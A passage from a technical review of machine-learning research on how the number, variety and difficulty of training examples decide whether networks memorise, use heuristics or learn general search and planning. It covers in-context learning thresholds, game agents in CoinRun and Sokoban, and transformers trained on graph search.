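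They tested this account by changing how quickly the network learned each method. Slowing the learning of the induction head, without changing what the network could compute, roughly doubled the threshold. Supplying the chain's identity to the part of the network that retrieves the probabilities made memorising faster and raised the threshold about tenfold. They also trained 64 networks with different random starting parameters on 94 chains. Some formed the induction head early, others had not formed it after 50,000 steps, and few fell in between. Near the threshold, the method a network learns can therefore depend on chance.

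When trained on between 94 and about 7,000 chains, the network first learns the general method and later replaces it with recall, which gives a lower training error. A network trained on 1,000 chains can therefore pass a test on new chains but fail the same test later in training. The general method lasts longer as the number of chains approaches 7,000. According to the fitted curve, halving the gap to that number makes the method last about four times as long.

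Above 7,000 chains, the network should keep the general method indefinitely, because it cannot store and retrieve that many tables. This figure is an extrapolation, since training error is still falling slowly and no finite run can show that memorising will never begin. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains that networks had memorised, gave about 5,000. In a simplified model of the memorising mechanism, removing one layer from the part that retrieves the probabilities cut the threshold tenfold, which supports the idea that limited capacity prevents memorising.

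Gibson and colleagues found that the simplified model, which cannot form an induction head, also predicted new chains almost perfectly when it had enough training chains and a large enough summary. A mechanism that usually retrieves stored tasks can therefore also generalise, so identifying the mechanism is not always enough to tell whether a model is memorising or generalising.

### Why generality can come first

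The order in which the two methods appear follows from how much data each one needs, according to Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*. Their tasks are topics, and each topic is a list of probabilities for the *K* words of a small vocabulary. A document consists of *T* words drawn independently from one of *D* topics, and the training set contains *N* documents. If a word has appeared *c* times among the first *t* words of a document, the best general rule gives it a probability of

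(*c* + 1) / (*t* + *K*)

of coming next. A specialised network works out which training topic the document belongs to and uses that topic's stored probabilities.

To specialise, a network has to learn roughly *DK* numbers from *NT* words of text. Cagnetta and Christensen prove that the best possible learner has an average error of about *DK* / (2*NT*) above the minimum, so specialisation requires *N* to be well above *DK* / *T*. The general rule belongs to a family of simple rules with only *K*² adjustable numbers, however many topics there are. Learning it becomes worthwhile at about *K*² / (2*TG*) documents, when the error from limited data, *K*² / (2*NT*), falls below *G*, the improvement the rule offers over treating all words as equally likely. The network therefore learns the general rule first when the number of topics, *D*, is well above *K* / (2*G*).

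For example, suppose there is a vocabulary of 32 words, 512 topics and documents of 128 words, and *G* is 0.2. The general rule becomes worth learning at about 20 documents and specialisation at about 128. Doubling the number of topics moves specialisation to 256 documents and leaves the general rule at 20. With only 80 topics, both become worth learning at about 20 documents, so there is no period when only the general rule is worth learning.

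One-layer transformers followed both scales closely, without any fitted constants. As the training set grew, their error on new topics fell, then rose when they began to specialise. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that a network must eventually lose the general rule as its training data grows, unless a limit on its parameters or its training prevents this.

The regression experiments seem to conflict with this, since more data made those transformers better at new tasks above the threshold. This may be because they could not store 32,768 tasks accurately, just as a network trained on more than 7,000 Markov chains could not store them all accurately. But Raventós and colleagues trained their smaller transformer for four times as long without moving its threshold, and they suspect a difference in how the networks learn. Nobody has established whether such networks would specialise after much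 longer training.

Cagnetta and Christensen also object to calling the specialised method memorisation. The method stores topics rather than documents, so it predicts new documents well if their topics are familiar. Similarly, the recall method in regression handles new examples of an old task. These networks have memorised tasks, which only a test with new tasks can reveal.

Simpler models show the same dependence on the number of tasks. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, Bai and Huang (2026) derived the exact error on training tasks and on new ones throughout training, for a one-layer network without the usual non-linear step in its attention. They note that earlier studies of such networks found that in-context learning appears once the training tasks are diverse enough. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares five task counts from 24 to 192 with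 the total data fixed at 1.2 million sequences, so more tasks meant fewer sequences for each. More tasks narrowed the performance gap between training tasks and new ones for two types of learner. As the gap narrowed, a kernel learner, which combines fixed features, became less accurate on its training tasks. A learner that could also adapt its features mainly improved on new tasks.

### What the tasks have in common

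All these thresholds are numbers of tasks drawn from one source, and the models are tested on new tasks from the same source. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, point out that "task diversity" can also mean the number of different kinds of task, such as linear and quadratic regression. They study an intermediate case in which all tasks are linear but different groups of tasks use different combinations of the inputs.

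They prove that a simplified transformer, once trained, generalises to any combination of the directions its training tasks covered, including combinations that never occurred in training. It fails on directions outside that range. Suppose there are three inputs, and every training task gives the last one a weight of zero. Some tasks use only the first input and others use only the second. The network can then solve a new task that uses both, but a million more tasks that ignore the last input would not prepare it for one that depends on it.

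Training on several groups of tasks also made learning faster. Networks trained for in-context learning often go through a long period of little progress before their error suddenly drops. Kwon and colleagues show that their network spends this period learning what the groups have in common, then quickly learns what is specific to each. The period was shorter with several overlapping groups than with a single group that covered the same range of tasks.

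### From a hundred to a hundred thousand game levels

Agents in video games show a more gradual change. In CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps past saws, enemies and lava to reach a coin at the end of a level generated by a program. In 2020, researchers trained two agents on each of seven training sets, which ranged from 100 to 100,000 levels, and tested them on levels from the full range that the program can produce. They also examined eight features, or patterns of internal activity that might correspond to objects in the game, in each agent's network. Two researchers judged whether each feature consistently picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the network's estimate of success made sense.

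| Training levels | Success on unseen levels (%) | Features judged interpretable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63 | 20 |
| 300 | 67 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 74 | 14 |
| 3,000 | 90 | 35 |
| 10,000 | 97 | 68 |
| 30,000 | 99 | 85 |
| 100,000 | 99 | 84 |

The figures are averages over both agents and, for the features, both judges. Every agent completed more than 99 per cent of its training levels, so the training scores showed almost none of the difference. The two agents trained on 100 levels completed 62 and 64 per cent of unseen levels. The network's estimate of its chance of success rose smoothly during each training level, which suggests that it had memorised how long the level would last. Its features focused on irrelevant background objects.

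The researchers proposed a "diversity hypothesis" to explain these results. It holds that a network usually forms interpretable features at a given level of detail, such as colours or whole objects, if and only if its training is varied enough at that level. CoinRun varies the positions of objects, and the interpretable features were the ones that detected objects. The game has only a few visual patterns, and the features for these seemed to be memorised arrangements of colours. The researchers did not expect variety to be enough in every case, because representing something that varies but is irrelevant to the task does not help a network perform it.

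They called the hypothesis "highly unproven". The scoring was subjective. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one judge found 52.5 per cent of the features interpretable and the other found 8.75 per cent. The judges did not know how many levels each network had trained on, but they could sometimes guess from the network's estimates of success. They also stopped scoring once the trend seemed clear, which could have biased the result. The data on unseen levels do not have these problems, and most of the improvement there came between 1,000 and 10,000 training levels.

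The researchers also showed that an agent used the features they had found. They edited a network trained on an unlimited supply of levels to stop it using its feature for saws. It then failed 12.76 per cent of levels by hitting a saw, up from 0.37 per cent, while its failures from enemies hardly changed. When they instead made the saws invisible to the unedited agent, it failed about 32 per cent of levels by hitting one, so the network must have had other ways of detecting saws.

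None of this requires planning. The CoinRun network received one picture at a time and had no memory, though two shaded squares in the picture showed its current speed. It could not make a plan and follow it over the next twenty frames. It might have predicted the results of a few moves afresh in every frame, but the researchers found features for coins, enemies and obstacles, which a rule such as "jump when a saw is close" could use directly. Some of its failures fit such a rule. In one, an enemy moved in front of a saw and briefly hid it, and the agent drifted into the saw's path because it could no longer see the saw.

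The agent had therefore learned a general method, which may have consisted entirely of heuristics. Later experiments moved the coin to test whether the agent had learned to seek it or merely to run to the end of the level. The transformers that crossed their thresholds had not learned to plan, since neither ridge regression nor an induction head compares courses of action. Some researchers have suggested that transformers solve regression problems by running gradient descent inside their layers. This would make them learned optimisers of a kind, because they would be searching for weights that fit the examples. Raventós and colleagues noted that this idea still needed testing on trained networks.

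### Measuring the gap between old and new levels

The usual measure of memorisation in games is the difference between scores on training and unseen levels, but it can mislead. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, recommends comparing both scores with those of an agent that presses buttons at random. In the Procgen version of CoinRun, where the coin is worth 10 points, random play averages 3.28 points on unseen levels. The experiment with 100 to 100,000 levels used an earlier version, in which random play may do better or worse, but its 63 per cent should still be compared with random play rather than with zero.

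Heist, another Procgen game, requires the agent to collect keys and open locks to reach a gem. Keshari trained agents on 200 levels, and after 8 million steps they scored 2.88 on unseen levels, no better than random play at 3.15. A longer run of 25 million steps, which also used more parallel copies of the game, raised the score on training levels to 6.94, well above random play, but did not improve the score on unseen levels. The gap between training and unseen scores grew because the agents learned something that helped only on familiar levels. An agent that had learned nothing would have almost no gap, so a small gap is a good sign only when the scores are high.

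How an agent chooses its moves can matter more than the number of levels. A network usually gives a probability for each action, and the tester can either draw an action at random from these probabilities or always take the most likely one. In the game Miner, the same networks scored 5.93 on unseen levels with random draws and 0.60 with the most likely action, while random play scored 1.17. Keshari found that most published test programs used random draws without explicitly choosing them at the point of testing. With random draws, an agent that keeps repeating a failed move may escape by chance, so its score partly reflects luck and persistence.

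### Sokoban: levels, computation and memory

Sokoban is a harder test because its pushes are irreversible. Guez and colleagues trained two recurrent networks on sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 900,000 levels. The smaller network has one layer of memory cells and runs it once before each move. The larger one has three layers and runs them three times. The larger network has only about 17 per cent more parameters, because the repeated runs reuse the same ones, but it performs about three times as much computation.

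With 10,000 training levels, the larger network's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on test levels than on training levels, compared with a gap of 33.5 points for the smaller network. The larger network also did better on test levels at every dataset size. A similar experiment in Boxworld, a puzzle about opening boxes with coloured keys in the right order, gave much the same result.

This is the opposite of what happened in regression, where enlarging a small transformer raised the number of tasks it needed. A possible reason is that a wider transformer has more room to store tasks, while the larger Sokoban network has little more room but does much more computation for each move. The extra computation is useful to a general method but not to a stored list of moves. Planning would benefit from it, but so would a heuristic that refines its answer in several steps.

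The Sokoban agents trained on 1,000 levels solved a smaller share of their own training levels than those trained on more. This was unexpected, because a network usually fits a smaller training set better, as the CoinRun agents did. Guez and colleagues suggest that the cause is exploration. In supervised learning the training data contain the answers, but a reinforcement learning agent has to solve a level at least once before it can memorise the solution, and an untrained agent rarely solves a Sokoban level. A large set contains more levels that are easy enough to solve early on, and what the agent learns from them helps it with harder ones. A set of only 1,000 levels may lack this gradual progression, and the agent can get stuck with a poor strategy.

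More levels can therefore help an agent in two ways, by making memorisation harder and by making any kind of learning easier. To separate these effects, Guez and colleagues also trained the networks to copy an expert's moves, which removes the need to explore. Both networks then fitted small training sets about equally well, but the larger one still predicted the expert's moves better on test levels, so exploration does not explain all of its advantage.

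The network's design also made a large difference when every network used the same easy, unfiltered kind of levels.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Test levels solved after 20 million steps (%) | After 1 billion steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger recurrent network | 2.0 | 80 | 99 |
| Deep residual network, no memory | 52.6 | 14 | 96 |
| Convolutional network, no memory | 2.1 | 25 | 92 |
| I2A, which simulates possible futures | 7.8 | 21 | 84 |
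| Recurrent network without a spatial layout | 2.2 | 5 | 74 |
| ATreeC, arranged like a search tree | 3.3 | 1 | 57 |
| Value iteration network | 0.06 | 12 | 56 |

I2A, ATreeC and the value iteration network all have a structure that imitates a planning method. Yet after a billion steps they had solved fewer levels than the larger recurrent network, the residual network and the convolutional network, which have no such structure. The comparison is not entirely even, because the value iteration network is far smaller than the others and was designed for finding routes. On that task, in grids of 32 by 32 squares, it solved 80 per cent of problems after a million steps, compared with 30 per cent for the recurrent network. After ten million steps, the recurrent network was slightly ahead, at 99 per cent against 97. A built-in planning method seems to help early in training on tasks it suits, but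 it can be a handicap on others.

The recurrent network without a spatial layout solved only 74 per cent, so memory alone was not enough. In the successful recurrent network, each square of the board has its own memory cells, which exchange information with the cells of neighbouring squares. Repeating the same layers was not essential either. A version with nine different layers, each used once before a move, learned more slowly at first but reached a similar score on the easy levels. On medium levels it overtook the network that used three layers three times, solving 94 per cent against 91.5 per cent.

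The residual network solved 96 per cent of unseen levels, even though it had no memory and so could not carry a plan from one move to the next. It could still have used its many layers to plan from scratch before every move. But the result shows that even in Sokoban, an agent can score highly on new levels without remembering a plan.

### Very large collections of tasks

Later projects extended the same approach from one game to many. DeepMind's XLand (2021) generates three-dimensional worlds and goals for the agents in them. In 2023, DeepMind trained an agent called AdA in an expanded version. AdA's memory lasts across several attempts at the same task, so it can fail at an unfamiliar task and do better on the next attempt. Kinetix, from researchers at the University of Oxford, generates two-dimensional physics tasks in which an agent controls motors and thrusters. *DiscoGen* (2026) generates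 tasks in which the goal is to discover machine learning algorithms.

*DiscoGen* explains that a small number of configuration variables defines each task in such systems. Ten variables with ten possible values each give ten billion tasks, far more than any threshold in the experiments with transformers or single games. But these tasks differ in only ten respects, and a heuristic that accounts for all ten could work on all of the tasks. AdA's improvement between attempts shows that it uses what happened earlier. It could be predicting the results of different actions and choosing among them, or following a simpler rule, such as repeating what worked and changing what did not.

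## Which examples teach search and which teach shortcuts

Nobody knows exactly what procedure a network would need to solve billions of generated tasks, so researchers cannot easily use such collections to learn which examples lead a network to search. Finding a route on a graph is a simpler problem. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with links between some of them, like towns joined by roads. Computer scientists have had good route-finding algorithms for decades, so researchers can check whether a trained network uses one. They can also control how far ahead the network has to look.

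### Look-ahead distance

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2024) trained small transformers to take a graph with one-way links, a start and a goal, and name the next node on a route to the goal. The paper measures each problem's difficulty by its look-ahead distance, which is the length of the route to the goal or of the longest wrong route from the start, whichever is shorter. If the route to the goal takes ten steps and the only other route ends after two, the look-ahead distance is two, because a network can rule out the wrong route by searching two steps ahead.

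The researchers compared three training distributions. In a "naive" graph, the nodes are in a line and randomly placed links all point to the right. Most of these problems have a look-ahead distance of one or two, and longer distances are exponentially rarer, even though the graphs look varied. In a "star" graph, several chains of equal length lead out from the start, and the goal is at the end of one. The "balanced" distribution has equal shares of problems at every distance up to 20, the longest that fits in the network's input. The researchers built its graphs so that heuristics do not help.

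A simple heuristic solves every problem with a distance of one: step to the goal if it is next to the start, and otherwise avoid nodes that lead nowhere. Naive graphs therefore do little to teach a network anything more. After training on 883 million naive examples, a six-layer transformer still had low accuracy at distances included in its training, such as five. The same design trained on star graphs did reasonably well on balanced problems but less well on naive ones. When trained on balanced graphs, it was nearly perfect on all three kinds. The graphs were the same size in each case, up to 41 nodes, so the difference came from the mix of problems.

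Saparov and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the links with sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus" and asked for the next step of a proof. But a network that learned to search from balanced examples with distances of up to 12 succeeded only up to a distance of 14.

### The algorithm inside the network

To find out how the successful networks worked, Saparov and colleagues examined attention, the mechanism that copies information between positions in a transformer's input. They changed the attention weights one at a time and recorded which changes affected the answer. Then they altered parts of the input to see what information each important weight depended on.

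For each node, the network stores a list of other nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges some of these lists. If node 1's list contains node 3, and node 3's list contains node 5, the network can add node 5 to node 1's list. The lists can double in length at each layer, so six layers could in principle cover about 64 steps. The researchers call this path-merging. They found it in almost all the problems they examined, but not in an untrained network. This is a search because the network computes, for all nodes in parallel, which others they can reach before it selects a move.

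After training on distances up to 12, the network generalized only to distance 14 because it did not always merge the longest lists available. It had more layers than its training problems required, so training did not reward it for using each layer fully.

Larger graphs were harder to learn even with balanced data. For each graph size, the researchers trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points, with 236 million examples each. The share that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger networks did not reliably need less training than smaller ones.

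Letting the network work in intermediate steps helped only partly. In one version, the network carried out a depth-first search, which follows one route until it reaches a dead end, then backs up and tries another. The network had to name only the next node to visit, given the nodes visited so far. Three layers were enough to learn this at every graph size tested, but learning was still harder on larger graphs. Larger networks needed fewer examples, but no less computation. All these networks were tiny, and Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that much larger ones might behave differently.

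### Problems beyond a network's capacity

Balanced training works partly because it includes enough hard problems, but hard problems can also teach a shortcut, as Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*. Their networks take a graph with two-way links and output whether a route connects each pair of nodes. A planner has to trace routes in the same way, although this task doesn't involve choosing a move.

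A two-layer transformer was trained to predict which pairs of nodes in a graph are connected by a path. Its training graphs were random, with 20 nodes and an 8 per cent chance of a link between each pair. It got every pair right on almost every new graph of this kind. It was then tested on graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes, and on graphs made of two separate groups of ten in which every node was linked to all the others in its group. It got almost none of these graphs entirely right. Deeper networks and different training settings did not solve the problem.

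The two-layer network was large enough for the chains. Ye and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can solve every graph in which connected nodes are at most 3^*L* links apart by the shortest route. They call this limit the network's capacity, and for two layers it is nine links.

Number the nodes in one chain from 1 to 10. At the start, each node's list contains itself and its neighbours. In each layer, a node copies the lists of all nodes whose lists overlap with its own:

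- Before the first layer, node 1 has the list {1, 2} and node 3 has {2, 3, 4}. Both contain node 2, so node 1 copies node 3's list and now reaches node 4, three links away.
- Node 7's list has meanwhile grown to cover nodes 4 to 10. It shares node 4 with node 1's list, so the second layer extends node 1's list to node 10, nine links away.

An eleventh node would be out of reach. In general, if every list extends *r* links, two lists can overlap when their nodes are up to 2*r* links apart. The copied list extends *r* links further, so each layer triples the range.

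The experiments matched this limit closely. Simplified two-layer networks were at least 99 per cent accurate for nodes up to 9 links apart, and three-layer networks for nodes up to 27 links apart. Both were unreliable beyond those distances. An ordinary two-layer transformer had the same nine-link limit.

### Tracing links or counting them

The network that failed on the chains had learned a mixture of two methods. In the simplified transformer, the weights *W* of each layer can be split into two parts:

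*W* = *A* ⊗ *I* + *B* ⊗ *J*.

Here *I* is the identity matrix, *J* is a matrix filled with ones, and *A* and *B* are small matrices of learned numbers that set the strength of each part. The symbol ⊗ means that each number in the small matrix multiplies a full copy of the large one. Ye and colleagues call the part with *I* the algorithmic channel. It compares two nodes by counting the entries that their lists share, which is how the network traces routes. The part with *J*, the heuristic channel, multiplies the lengths of the two lists regardless of their contents, so it gives a high score to any two nodes that both have many links.

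In a random graph, well-connected nodes usually belong to the same large cluster, so this shortcut is often right. It fails on the two separate groups of ten, where every node's list has ten entries, counting the node itself. For two nodes in different groups, the lists have no entries in common, so the algorithmic score is 0, while the heuristic score is 10 × 10 = 100.

Training has two phases. In the first, both channels grow, because both raise the scores of nodes that are close together, and such nodes are connected. This phase lasted about 200 of 10,000 training steps in an experiment with a one-layer network. In the second, the outcome depends on the balance between two kinds of example. Graphs with separate parts weaken the heuristic channel, because it scores nodes in different parts as connected. The heuristic channel grows stronger when examples contain connected nodes that are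 too far apart for the network to trace a route between them.

In a two-layer network, the algorithmic channel gives a score of zero to two nodes that are ten links apart, even though they are connected. Only the heuristic channel can reduce this error, so gradient descent strengthens it. When nodes are at most nine links apart, the algorithmic channel can already give them a high score, so training on them does little to strengthen the heuristic channel.

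### Removing the hardest examples

This account suggests removing the training graphs that exceed the network's capacity. When Ye and colleagues did this for a one-layer network, the algorithmic channel accounted for nearly all of its weights. They also trained an ordinary two-layer transformer only on random graphs whose connected nodes were at most nine links apart. It solved the pairs of chains that the network trained on all the graphs had failed to solve, and it improved on the separate groups.

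The restricted training set was less varied and easier than the original. The extra graphs in the original had taught the network to count links, so more varied and more difficult data can make a network less likely to learn search.

Training that is too easy also fails. A one-layer network has a capacity of three. When its training graphs were limited to a distance of two, it solved test chains of size two but not size three. With a limit of four, it did poorly on both. A limit of three gave the best overall result. Saparov's networks similarly failed to search far beyond their training distances.

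The same reasoning may explain why deeper networks did not help in the original experiment. A three-layer network has a capacity of 27, and a graph with 20 nodes cannot have a route longer than 19 links, so no example was too hard, but none came close to the limit either. The balanced distribution that worked for Saparov and colleagues contained many long problems, and its longest distance was 20, which six layers of path-merging can easily cover.

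A few examples beyond capacity do little harm. Ye and colleagues varied the share of these examples, and the network still solved every pair of test chains as long as the algorithmic channel made up more than about 90 per cent of its weights. They do not give a general figure for how many such examples a network can tolerate.

The proofs apply to a simplified transformer in which each layer adds its output to a growing list of results instead of combining it with the earlier ones. The exact upper limit also assumes that no weight is negative. The account of training also assumes random graphs, a modified measure of error, and weights that treat all nodes alike. The evidence for ordinary transformers is experimental and covers small networks on one task.

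### Random walks and shortest routes

A planner also needs an accurate map. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers could learn the street map of Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, from taxi directions alone. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a series of directions such as "north" or "east", and the transformers learned to predict the next direction. The researchers took the start and end points from real taxi records and generated three kinds of routes: the shortest possible, the shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and random walks.

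All the networks did well on the usual tests. Nearly 100 per cent of the turns they predicted were legal, and they produced valid routes for at least 96 per cent of new journeys. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then looked for errors in the map behind these predictions. Two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination can legally continue in the same ways, so a network with a correct map should accept the same continuations after both. A perfect map scores 1 on this test. They also forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one, and counted how often it still produced a valid route.

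| Training routes | Number (millions) | Same-place score | Valid with no detours (%) | Detour at 1% of turns | At 10% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 | 0.10 | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 |
| Shortest, altered street lengths | 31 | 0.05 | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 |
| Random walks | 91 | 0.50 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 74 |

The random walks gave a much more accurate map. A likely reason is that they reach the same intersection in many different ways and often continue after a wrong turn, so they show how to recover from one, which shortest routes never do.

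The comparison is flawed because there were about 31 times as many random walks as shortest routes. The network trained on random walks was also larger, with 1.5 billion parameters rather than 89 million. But the network trained on routes with altered street lengths was just as large, and it did no better than the one trained on shortest routes despite having over ten times as many examples. Network size and the number of examples alone therefore do not seem to explain the result.

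Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello. A network trained on artificially generated games kept making legal moves after forced detours, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. Expert examples show good choices but cover fewer of the situations a planner might have to consider. Random walks show where the streets lead but not which route to choose.

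Even the map learned from random walks was badly wrong. When the researchers reconstructed it from the network's routes, it contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Too little training caused some of these errors. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained networks on the same random walks six times instead of once. Their standard network scored 0.65 on the same-place test and completed 85 per cent of routes with detours at 75 per cent of turns. When they also trained the network to predict its own next internal state, these figures rose to 0.71 and 95 per cent.

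### Answers that remove the need to search

The taxi networks learned by predicting each direction from the correct directions before it. Language models learn from text the same way, using a method called teacher forcing. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) show in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that teacher forcing can prevent a network from learning to look ahead, even on a very simple task.

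The task uses star graphs like those of Saparov and colleagues, but the network has to write out the whole route. Suppose the start is node 5, the goal is node 9, and the right route is 5, 12, 3, 9. When the network is trained to predict the node after 12, its input already includes 12. Only one link leads onwards from 12, so the network can find 3 by looking up that link. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

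The cheat works for every node except the first one after the start, because several links lead out of the start. To predict that node correctly, the network has to find out which arm of the star ends at the goal. Once it has learned the cheat, this prediction is the only part of each example that can still teach it to look ahead.

The networks never learned to make that prediction. They fitted 200,000 training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs with *d* arms they found the right route about one time in *d*, the same as guessing. This happened with transformers, including the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and with Mamba, a different network design. When given a wrong first node, the networks almost always followed that arm to its end. More training examples would not prevent the cheat, because it works on all of them.

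The first node is hard to learn by itself because the network gets no credit for a partly correct method. One way to find it is to start at the goal and trace the links backwards, but a mistake at any step gives a wrong answer. If the method has five steps, with ten possible operations at each, only one of the 100,000 combinations works.

Bachmann and Nagarajan solved the problem by training the networks to write the route backwards, which makes every prediction easy because only one link leads into each node. They also tried hiding the earlier nodes of the route during training, which prevents the shortcut. Hiding them worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the networks could not fit even the training examples.

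### Repairs to the path-star task

Smaller changes can also make the task learnable. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) trained small transformers with the usual next-token prediction and varied the examples. At least on small graphs, the networks could learn the task when the goal was sometimes partway along an arm or when arm length varied between graphs. Varying the number of arms did not seem to help. Some networks learned to solve star graphs by training on branching trees, although training directly on star graphs had failed.

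These changes work even though none of them removes the cheat completely, so the cheat cannot be the only cause of the failure. Frydenlund argues that they work because they break the task into parts. When the goal is one link from the start, the network can learn a single backward step, and goals further away require it to repeat that step. Star graphs of a fixed size don't provide these intermediate problems. This would also explain why Saparov and colleagues had more success, since their star graphs varied in length.

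Frydenlund's methods stopped working as the graphs grew. He also doubts that the task is about planning, because some networks failed even after they correctly identified one end of an arm and only had to trace the rest of it.

Another repair is to train the network to predict several future nodes at once, as Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*. On star graphs with two arms, predicting one extra node was enough to reach 100 per cent accuracy with 500,000 examples, while ordinary training stayed at 50 per cent. They also proved, for a simplified two-layer transformer and the smallest possible star graph, that this training leads the network to find the goal first and then trace backwards from it.

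They also tested trees that branch at every node, where the cheat doesn't work. Ordinary training began to succeed with more data, but predicting several nodes still worked better in most cases. Predicting several symbols at a time also helped with 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the network has to find values that satisfy many conditions at once. Accuracy rose from 10 per cent with ordinary training to 87 per cent when the network learned to predict seven symbols at a time.

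### Easier problems as steps to harder ones

A network may learn nothing from a hard example even when it has the capacity to solve it. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained each network on star graphs with arms of one fixed length and asked only for the first node. This setup rules out the Clever Hans cheat, but it also removes the easier problems from which a network could learn part of the method.

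An eight-layer transformer trained from scratch learned to look three steps ahead but not four, and adding layers did not help. The much larger language models GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned to look five steps ahead after further training on the task. After training on problems with six, seven or eight steps, they did no better than guessing. Yet models trained on shorter problems could solve some problems with up to eight steps, so they could carry out the longer search but could not discover it from the longer problems alone.

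The small transformer first learned to name any neighbour of the start node, which is no better than guessing. It then either learned the full method or memorised the training graphs. No useful heuristic exists for these graphs, so memorisation was the only other way to reduce the training error.

In contrast, Saparov and colleagues trained small networks on a balanced mix of short and long problems, and these networks learned to search much further ahead. They also differed from the transformers in Xu and colleagues' experiments in other ways, such as being able to pass information between any two positions in the input rather than only forwards. But Frydenlund's networks could also pass information only forwards, and varying the problem lengths helped them too.

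Together, the experiments suggest that hard examples teach search if the network can solve them with a general method and can learn parts of that method from easier examples. When examples are beyond the network's capacity, training favours any heuristic that predicts the answer. A network with enough capacity may still guess or memorise if it has no easier examples to learn from first. The same dataset could therefore teach one network to search and a smaller one to use a shortcut.

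A narrow range of easier examples is sometimes enough. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses an agent that explores a tree one node at a time without seeing the whole tree in advance. Training on trees with one level of branches does not teach the agent to back up from a dead end deeper in a tree, because those trees have no deeper branches. Adding trees with two levels teaches it to do this, and it can then search deeper trees than any in its training. This is a proof about a simplified transformer whose parts are trained in separate stages.

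*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves a similar result for graphs with loops and dead ends. A two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search and apply it to new graphs if it trains on a carefully chosen set of searches that treats all the nodes alike. The proof keeps the network's first layer fixed. The paper also proves that a transformer with *k* layers, where *k* is at least three, can look 1 + 2^(*k* − 3) steps ahead before each move, which is two steps with three layers and nine with six. This shows only that suitable weights exist, and the proof about learning does not extend to the deeper networks.

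## Telling planning from heuristics by behaviour

In the graph experiments, researchers knew what a good algorithm looked like and could search the network for it. They can study many other agents only by choosing situations and watching what the agents do. A situation is informative if a planner would act differently in it from an agent using a heuristic, and such situations are rare in ordinary play.

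### Larger problems

Guez and colleagues trained their Sokoban agents on levels with four boxes and tested them on boards of the same size with up to seven. With seven boxes, the larger network's performance fell by 3.5 per cent and the smaller one's by 18.5 per cent. The larger network still solved over 90 per cent of these levels.

A stored list of moves is useless on such levels. As Bush and colleagues point out, a planner that searches for routes from boxes to targets can search for seven routes as well as four. But the heuristic "push each box to the nearest target" also works with any number of boxes. To tell planning from this heuristic, a tester needs levels where pushing a box to the nearest target blocks a corridor, and should report the results on those levels separately.

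The size of the loss does not measure how much an agent plans, either. I2A, which has a built-in model for simulating possible futures, lost 34 per cent in the same test, more than either network without one.

Guez and colleagues also tried their nine-layer network on the hard levels. It solved 80 per cent of them in under 48 minutes. A program that combined an explicit tree search with a small network solved 94 per cent but took ten hours. If the nine-layer network was searching, it probably examined far fewer possibilities than that program did, or had better heuristics to guide it.

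### Extra time to think

Extra time before acting should help a planner but not a rule that gives its answer immediately. Guez and colleagues tested this by making trained agents stand idle for up to ten steps at the start of a level, while the network kept running on an unchanged board. Success on medium levels rose by about 5 per cent. A simple LSTM, a recurrent network without a spatial layout, did not improve.

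*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) studied the same type of agent and found that idle steps helped more on levels with long solutions. On one level, six idle steps prevented an early mistake that the agent otherwise made. Avoiding fatal early pushes probably doesn't explain the whole gain, since the agent takes more than six steps on average to push its first box even without idle steps.

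A heuristic could also improve with extra time. In these networks, information spreads mainly between neighbouring squares, so a rule that depends on whether a winding corridor leads to a target may need several runs to work. The benefit of extra time did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examines on the same level, so the network may be searching differently from A* or not searching at all.

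An agent that plans can still fail this test. MuZero plans because its designers built a search into it. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) let trained MuZero agents simulate up to 625 sequences of moves before each action, instead of the 10 to 50 they normally used in most tasks. Sokoban scores rose slightly, but the median score across tasks fell by 4.7 percentage points, possibly because small errors in the learned model add up over long simulations.

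### Blocked routes

A detour test puts an obstacle between an agent and something it wants. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) proposes a version for a simulated world in which agents collect beans, using a fence that blocks movement but not sight. An agent that always steps towards the beans it sees will get stuck at the fence, while a planner will walk away from the beans to get around it. But an agent may also get around the fence without planning, by following the edge of any obstacle it meets or by wandering at random when blocked. A planner can fail if it has never met a fence and predicts that it can walk wherever it can see.

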